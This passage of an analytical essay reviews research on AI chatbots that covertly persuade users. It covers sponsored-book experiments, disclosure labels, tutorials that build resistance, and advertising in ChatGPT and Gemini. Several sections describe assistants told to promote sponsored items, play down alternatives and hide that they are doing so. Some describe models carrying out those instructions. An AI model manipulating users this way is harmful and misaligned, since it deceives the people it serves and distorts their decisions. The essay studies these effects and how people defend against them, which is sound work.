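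The wording of the disclosure may affect whether people resist. Many shoppers probably regard the familiar word "sponsored" as harmless, whereas it is unusual to read that a chatbot has instructions to change your opinion and to hide that it is doing so. Salvi and colleagues suggest that people noticed the labels without connecting them to the assistant's arguments. The labels were on the sponsored books, but the assistant seems to have been most effective when it played down the other books, and nothing on the screen marked those descriptions as slanted.

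The assistant could also respond to the labels, and occasionally presented sponsorship as a sign of quality. The chatbot in the policy experiment had no information about the card, so it could not explain it away. Wording is the most promising explanation, because the tags in Smith and colleagues' interface pointed to particular phrases and succeeded. But that experiment differed from the bookshop experiment in many other ways.

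A small loss of enthusiasm can lower someone's rating of an option, but it changes their choice only if they come to prefer another. Suppose the assistant has persuaded someone to rate the sponsored novel 80 out of 100 and the next best 60. If the label lowers his rating of the sponsored novel to 70, he will still choose it. The labels may therefore have weakened people's preferences without changing many of their decisions. This remains a guess because Salvi and colleagues did not ask people to rate each book before and after the conversation.

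A further experiment could separate some of these explanations by testing the more explicit card in the bookshop. Some shoppers would see only "Sponsored" labels, while others would read the assistant's instructions to promote certain books and play down the rest. If reading the instructions cut sponsored choices by half, the original disclosure probably failed because of its wording. If it changed people's ratings but not their choices, the difference between attitudes and choices would be the more likely explanation.

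### The missing test

All of these disclosures added a warning to a conversation, so they do not show whether an AI gains influence by seeming to be a helpful assistant. Testing that would require giving people identical advice and changing only whether it appears to come from a helper or an advocate.

Most of Rauchfleisch and Jungherr's design would work for testing whether people resist once the AI's intent is disclosed. Everyone would talk to the same chatbot, running on the same instructions, and the server would have no record of which group they were in. One group would read that the chatbot was a general assistant for people who want to think through an issue. Another would read that a campaign ran it to win support for the policy. A third group would talk to it about something unrelated, to show how much opinions shift without any persuasion. Researchers would ask half the participants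 about the chatbot's aims before asking for their final opinion and the other half afterwards, in case the question made them suspicious.

The chatbot's stated role could affect how suspicious people are, how much they are persuaded, or both, as in the comparison suggested earlier between a shopping assistant and a sales agent. If the role affects neither, people are probably judging the chatbot by what it writes. But a very one-sided conversation could also produce this result, because people would find it hard to believe that the chatbot is a neutral helper.

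Groups of about 500 people would be enough to detect a fairly small effect of the description. Rauchfleisch and Jungherr calculated that their sample had a 97.8% chance of detecting a difference of 0.20 standard deviations. Testing the machine heuristic as well would require adding a human helper and a human advocate, to see whether the advocate's role reduces a person's influence more than an AI's. Detecting a difference between those two reductions takes about four times as many people as detecting a difference of the same size between two groups.

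Several studies come close to testing whether people resist an AI once its intent is disclosed. Boissin and colleagues compared an AI with a supposed expert, but both tried to correct a false belief, so neither looked like an advocate. In *A Crowdsourced Study of ChatBot Influence in Value-Driven Decision Making Scenarios* (2025), chatbots argued for higher or lower spending without revealing that they were taking a side. Participants generally trusted them and often treated them as neutral aides. The study varied what the chatbots argued but not how the researchers described them, so the trust could have come from the chatbots' role, the fact that they were machines, or their arguments.

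In *Influencing human–AI interaction by priming beliefs about AI* (2023), Pataranutaporn, Liu, Finn and their colleagues told each of 310 people that a mental health chatbot either cared about them, had no motives or would try to deceive them. According to MIT News' *Is AI in the eye of the beholder?*, 88% of those told that it cared believed the description they were given, as did 79% of those told that it had no motives, but only 44% of those told that it would try to deceive them. People told that it cared also rated its advice as more effective.

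This suggests that people accept an innocent account of a chatbot's motives more readily than a sinister one, which would favour an AI advisor that presents itself as a helper. But the chatbots did not argue for anything, so the experiment measured impressions rather than persuasion. People also talked to the chatbots for about half an hour before judging them, and may have disbelieved the sinister description because the chatbot behaved well.

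*Perceived political bias in large language models reduces persuasive abilities* reports the most relevant experiment on persuasion itself. 2,144 Americans discussed an economic question with ChatGPT, which tried to talk them out of a view that most academic economists reject. Some had first read that ChatGPT was trained on data skewed towards sources favouring the party they opposed. The strongest version of this message also included a picture of OpenAI's Sam Altman with a politician from that party. ChatGPT had the same instructions for everyone, but it was less persuasive when people thought it was biased against their side.

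This doesn't isolate the effect of an advocate's role, because the warning also linked ChatGPT to a disliked party, and the comparison group read nothing about ChatGPT's role. An advocate doesn't have to be from the opposing side. For example, the shopper may well expect a laptop maker's chatbot to recommend the company's laptops, but he has no political reason to resent it.

The last of these studies, *Do Consumers Accept AIs as Moral Compliance Agents?* (2026), compares humans with machines. In an experiment with about 600 people, the researchers varied how strongly descriptions of both an AI and a human suggested ulterior motives. The descriptions shifted people's suspicions as intended, but people still attributed weaker ulterior motives to the AI than to the human, even when the researchers had tried to make the two seem equally suspect. This is some of the best direct evidence that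 people give machines the benefit of the doubt about motives. However, the outcome was willingness to buy, and neither agent tried to change anyone's mind, so we don't know whether an AI advocate would keep this advantage in an argument.

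## Whether users can learn to recognise persuasion on their own

Disclosure works only if the chatbot's operator is honest, and a retailer that wants to steer customers unnoticed has no reason to be. Users would then have only their own suspicion to protect them. People became wary of salespeople and advertisers without seeing their instructions, so they might eventually become wary of AI advisors too.

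### What learning requires

To learn to recognise when an advisor is steering him, a shopper needs a cue that distinguishes steering from help, feedback on whether his suspicions were right, and a rule that will still work next time. He can often get all three when dealing with salespeople. For example, a salesperson keeps returning to the expensive laptop, a friend later tells the shopper that the cheaper one would have been fine, and he concludes that people on commission recommend expensive things.

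An AI advisor can reveal its bias if it promotes something strongly enough. In the eBook experiments, few people suspected the assistant that openly promoted sponsored books, but Salvi and colleagues found that those who did usually named the right ones. Even when the assistant had instructions to be subtle, the few who suspected it identified sponsored books correctly 68% of the time. The figure was 38% when the assistant only listed sponsored books first and described all books neutrally, and 24% on the ordinary search page, close to the 20% expected from guessing. Few people reported bias in the last two conditions, so those two figures are imprecise. The results suggest that users could learn to notice one-sided descriptions, but would find it much harder to notice a biased order or selection.

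Feedback is harder to get. The students in Jones and colleagues' experiments became wary of an inaccurate assistant only if someone told them the right answers. A shopper who buys the $1,200 laptop will probably find that it works well, and he can't tell from using it that the chatbot was instructed to sell it. If he mistakenly rejects an honest recommendation, he never finds out how good the laptop was, so his suspicion goes uncorrected too.

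A general rule is also hard to form because the same assistant may be impartial on most questions and steer users on only a few. Suppose, as a hypothetical example, that it steers 5 answers in every 100, and that a user notices 4 of these but also wrongly suspects 10% of the honest answers, or 9 to 10 of them. His suspicions are then right less than a third of the time. If the assistant steered half its answers, the same user would have 40 correct suspicions and 5 mistaken ones. Accurate feedback about a rarely biased assistant could therefore teach the user to be less suspicious, and the 95 honest answers would also give him good reason to trust it.

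### What people have learned about advertising

Persuasion knowledge develops slowly, even for something as familiar as advertising. Esther Rozendaal, Moniek Buijzen and Patti Valkenburg (2010), in *Comparing Children's and Adults' Cognitive Advertising Competences in the Netherlands*, surveyed 294 children aged 8 to 12 and 198 young adults. By the age of 9 or 10, most children could recognise advertising as well as adults. But even at 12, they understood less well than adults that advertisements aim to sell things and change people's minds. Recognising an advertisement is therefore a separate skill from understanding its purpose.

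Friestad and Wright thought that people learn about persuasion from more than their own purchases. They also talk about it with others, watch marketers at work and read about marketing tactics in the news. This is probably the best reason for optimism about AI advisors. A single user cannot see that a chatbot gives thousands of people the same slanted answer, but a journalist or a former employee might expose it, giving readers of the story the feedback that their own conversations lacked.

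Adults have years of experience with sponsored articles and search advertisements, and many still don't recognise them. In *Going Native*, Bartosz Wojdynski and Nathaniel Evans (2016) showed 242 people a news page containing an article that an advertiser had paid for. Only 17 (7%) identified it as advertising. In *Reducing Native Advertising Deception*, Michelle Amazeen and Wojdynski (2019) found that fewer than one in ten of 738 American adults recognised a sponsored news article. Those who did recognise it argued against it more, as the persuasion knowledge model predicts.

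*An Empirical Investigation on Search Engine Ad Disclosure* (Dirk Lewandowski and colleagues, 2018) found a similar problem with search advertisements, even though they are older and more familiar. The researchers asked 1,000 German internet users to mark the advertisements and the ordinary results in screenshots of Google pages, and 1.3% marked everything correctly. The test was demanding, since anyone who overlooked a single advertisement would fail it. Still, the advertisements in all of these studies carried labels, which users would not have if a chatbot steered them covertly.

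Recognition may be low because it rarely matters, but higher stakes would improve it only if there were something to notice. A person who clicks on an advertisement for the shoes he was looking for has lost little, and might pay more attention when choosing a mortgage. The forewarning experiments support the idea that stakes matter, as warnings had almost no effect on people with little at stake.

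### Teaching people how chatbots work

Training could help users who would not learn from experience. Fan and colleagues tested this with 274 Americans in December 2025. Half worked through LLMimic, a tutorial of about 15 minutes in which they played the role of a language model being trained. They predicted the next word of a text, imitated sample answers, and picked which of two replies a scoring system would rate higher. The others watched an 11-minute video about the history of AI.

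Each participant then talked to one of three chatbots based on GPT-4o. One asked for donations to Save the Children, one tried to get money by any means without naming a cause, and one helped people choose a hotel while marking certain hotels as "Featured". Participants knew they would not really have to pay.

The tutorial reduced the odds of being persuaded by 42%. Odds are the chance of something happening divided by the chance of it not happening, so if half of the untrained people were persuaded, about 37% of the trained people would be. The result was only just significant (p = .045), and the confidence interval for the reduction runs from 4% to 65%.

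The tutorial had participants choose persuasive messages about losing weight and showed them how language models use emotional appeals and personal details. They used the persuasive chatbot soon afterwards, so the tutorial may have forewarned them rather than taught them a lasting skill. The study may also have underestimated the tutorial's effect, because both groups answered a question about whether language models can persuade people, which may have put the untrained group on guard.

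Trained participants said they knew more about AI, but they were not significantly more likely to say they notice when AI influences their decisions (5.53 out of 7, against 5.42). Neither people's ratings of their own AI literacy nor their trust in AI predicted whether the chatbot persuaded them. The tutorial may have made people harder to persuade without making them feel any better at recognising persuasion.

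Training would be less useful if it also made people reject good advice. General trust in AI fell by about 0.4 points out of 7 after both the tutorial and the video, with no significant difference between them. But both lessons discussed AI's limitations, and there was no group without a lesson. Fan and colleagues also did not measure trust in accurate advice separately, which would have required giving some people sound recommendations and counting how many people rejected them.

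Their results suggest that people became more resistant in general. The chatbots' success rates fell in all three scenarios, including the charity appeal, and Fan and colleagues acknowledge that the tutorial seems to make people resist legitimate persuasion as well as manipulation. Some results hint at better judgment. Among people who agreed to pay, those with training promised more to the charity ($71.81 against $62.45) and less to the chatbot with no cause ($43.18 against $60.82). But only 11 untrained people agreed to pay that chatbot, so the second comparison is weak evidence.

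The hotel scenario is the closest to everyday use of an AI advisor. People who had taken the tutorial spent about a third longer with the hotel assistant and rated it as more persuasive and more truthful. The truthfulness rating was based on whether they thought they had enough information to make an informed decision, so it may have been higher because they had gathered more information. If so, the tutorial made them more careful shoppers, which would be useful even when nobody is trying to persuade them.

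### How people resisted a debunking chatbot

Some people resist a chatbot without any training. In 2024 Thomas Costello, Gordon Pennycook and David Rand published an experiment with DebunkBot, a chatbot instructed to persuade people "very effectively" to abandon conspiracy theories they believed. In *A Research Agenda for Studying LLM-Powered Persuasion Technology to Mitigate Misinformation*, Wardle, Brown and Scales (2026) report from their own analysis of the transcripts that resistance played a central role among the participants most invested in their theory.

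Many psychologists have assumed that people trust a machine more if it seems human. Wardle and colleagues found that people who resisted a chatbot's persuasion sometimes attributed unflattering human qualities to it. The researchers call this negative anthropomorphism. One participant told the chatbot, "You interpret everything as sunshine and rainbows but the world is much darker." Another thought it took anything written down as the truth. Others dismissed it because it was a machine. One of them was tired of arguing with "a pile of wires and electrical impulses".

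These participants did not defer to a machine, but most of their objections had little to do with persuasive intent. Calling a chatbot gullible is a criticism of its competence, since it implies that the chatbot sincerely believes what it says and has been misled by official sources. Participants came closest to suspecting a motive when they argued some version of "All AI chatbots are programmed by liberals", which is at least an objection to the people behind the machine.

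They probably had not learned to recognise persuasion, either. DebunkBot was trying to persuade them, but it was also trying to correct a false belief, and they seem to have objected because it disagreed with them. Suspicion that depends on disagreement would not protect the same people from a chatbot that flattered their theory, or from one that recommended a laptop. Some may have decided not to change their minds and then looked for a reason. Wardle and colleagues' article gives examples rather than counts, so it does not show how common each objection was, or how often people who raised one changed their minds anyway.

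They also worry that people who resist persuasion may become too distrustful. Earlier research on advertising found that people who feel deceived by one campaign can come to distrust advertising in general. Someone who decides that all chatbots have a political agenda has a rule he can apply to new cases, but the rule is too broad, and it may lead him to distrust accurate advice about vaccines.

### Learning over months of use

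Users may need months to learn how an assistant behaves, but experiments rarely last more than an hour. No longitudinal study appears to have exposed the same people repeatedly to a persuasive chatbot and measured whether they get better at recognising persuasion. Some researchers have contacted participants weeks or months after a single conversation, but these follow-ups measure how long a change of opinion lasts, not whether people would be warier next time. Fan and colleagues, who tested people once, call for longer studies of their tutorial.

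The argument that users cannot keep up with companies' persuasion tactics is mostly theoretical but strong. Users learn only from their own conversations and seldom find out whether the advisor steered them, while a company can compare thousands of conversations to see which wording led to a sale. If users begin to distrust one tactic, such as faint praise for the alternatives, the company can switch to another, perhaps before most users have noticed the first.

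In the eBook experiments, instructing the assistant to be subtle roughly halved detection but also made it much less persuasive. If users learned to notice heavy-handed promotion, companies might have to use subtler methods that work less well. Users' persuasion knowledge would then give them some protection even if they never recognised the subtler methods.

### Advertising in chatbots

What users learn will depend on the cues that products give them, and these cues have changed quickly in 2026. In January, OpenAI's *Our approach to advertising and expanding access to ChatGPT* (2026) announced a principle of "answer independence", under which ads are separate from ChatGPT's answers and do not influence them. In February, the company began showing ads to American adults on its free and cheapest plans. According to OpenAI's *Testing ads in ChatGPT* (2026), the system matches ads to the topic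 of the conversation, past chats and earlier interactions with ads. It labels the ads as sponsored, and the rules of the test barred them from appearing near sensitive subjects such as health or politics.

The advertising business grew fast. OpenAI's *A milestone in expanding access to AI* (2026), published at the end of August, reported annualized ad revenue of $1 billion and repeated the promise about answers. By October 21, the business had more than 100,000 advertisers and covered 89 countries, according to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Ads expands to 26 new countries*.

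Google is moving in the same direction. Sood (2026), in *Google AI Mode is getting more ads*, reports that ads in AI Mode, Google's conversational search, are spreading to ten more countries and, in the United States, to follow-up questions. Google promises to label the ads clearly. Dosi (2026), in *Google Gemini, in arrivo la pubblicità basata sulle conversazioni*, reports that a Google DeepMind job advertisement revealed a plan to base ads in the Gemini assistant on users' conversations.

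A consistent label would teach users that labelled text is advertising and the rest is impartial. This rule works as long as companies keep their promise to leave advertising out of unlabelled text. But it would also make users less likely to suspect hidden promotion there, because unlabelled text would seem more neutral. Users could be badly misled if they applied the rule to a retailer's own chatbot, since the retailer may have made no such promise.

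Users have to take a company's word that it is keeping its promise, as they do with disclosure, because they can't easily check. Company policies can also change. Salvi and colleagues point out that companies now experimenting with sponsored content had earlier called advertising in chatbots "uniquely unsettling" and a "last resort". None of this is evidence that ads influence ChatGPT's answers.

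In March, OpenAI reported that ads had not affected its measures of consumer trust and that people rarely dismissed them. Users may have understood that the ads were separate from the answers and trusted that separation. Or they may have barely noticed the ads, as often happens with sponsored news articles. The company did not explain how it measured trust, so it is hard to tell which explanation is right.

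The ads, which started as listings below an answer, are also changing form. In September, OpenAI introduced a test of Sponsored Agents in *Reimagining advertising with AI*. People who click on one of these ads can start a conversation with an agent sponsored by a business. *챗GPT 광고, 배너 넘어 '대화형'으로⋯오픈AI, 후원 에이전트 시험* (최, 2026), a Korean news report, adds that the product labels these conversations as advertising and keeps them separate from ChatGPT's own answers and the user's original chat. In October, OpenAI added picture ads that appear while ChatGPT generates an image, according to its *Building advertising for the way people use AI* (2026). The company also plans to explore "more native" ways for businesses to interact with users.

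Sponsored Agents could make it easier or harder for users to learn to recognise persuasion. They give users practice with a conversational AI that openly represents a seller, and someone who has haggled with a few of them may start to question the neutrality of other chatbots. But conversations with Sponsored Agents and with the ordinary chatbot take place in the same app and probably feel much alike, and users may remember what an agent told them about a laptop but forget that a laptop maker sponsored it.

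Advertisers get feedback that users lack. OpenAI says that most campaigns are now billed by the click or optimised for outcomes such as sales, and that tools for tracking what people do after seeing an ad have become central to the system. It gives advertisers aggregate figures but no access to private chats. An advertiser can still find out which version of an ad sold more laptops, but the buyers learn nothing about why they chose one.

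### Rules against having an agenda

Some developers also publish rules about neutrality in the answers themselves. The February 2025 version of OpenAI's Model Spec, its rules for model behaviour, has a section called "Don't have an agenda". It forbids the assistant from steering users in pursuit of its own agenda, including by selective emphasis or by leaving out relevant viewpoints. The rule covers most of the tactics that users find hard to notice.

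But a rule about the model's own agenda reassures users only to a limited extent about the business that deploys it. In the eBook experiments, OpenAI's GPT-5.2, like the other companies' models, followed the researchers' instructions to promote sponsored books. A shopper who has heard that ChatGPT has no agenda may assume the same of a shop's chatbot that runs on an OpenAI model.

Developers have tried to measure the political neutrality of their models. In *Measuring political bias in Claude* (November 2025), Anthropic gave models 1,350 pairs of requests on the same subject from opposite political sides, such as requests to argue for each party's health policy. It used another model to grade whether the two answers were equally helpful and thorough. Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 94% for even-handedness, Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro 97% and OpenAI's GPT-5 89%. In *Defining and evaluating political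 bias in LLMs* (October 2025), OpenAI estimated that fewer than 0.01% of ChatGPT's answers in ordinary use showed signs of political bias.

All of these models are out of date, and both companies relied on AI graders and their own definitions of bias. Readers may disagree with those definitions, as when Democrats and Republicans both judged nearly all models to lean left. Political tests also don't measure whether an assistant favours certain laptops.

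Such tests can still detect a slant that no individual user would notice. Someone who asks for the case for one party's health policy sees one competent answer, and can't tell that the other party's supporters get a shorter one with more caveats. Users can make a rough comparison by rewording a question to favour the cheaper laptop, or by putting it to an assistant from another company. If the recommendation changes, they have a reason to ask why. But different assistants may share a bias, and few people will ask twice unless they are already suspicious.
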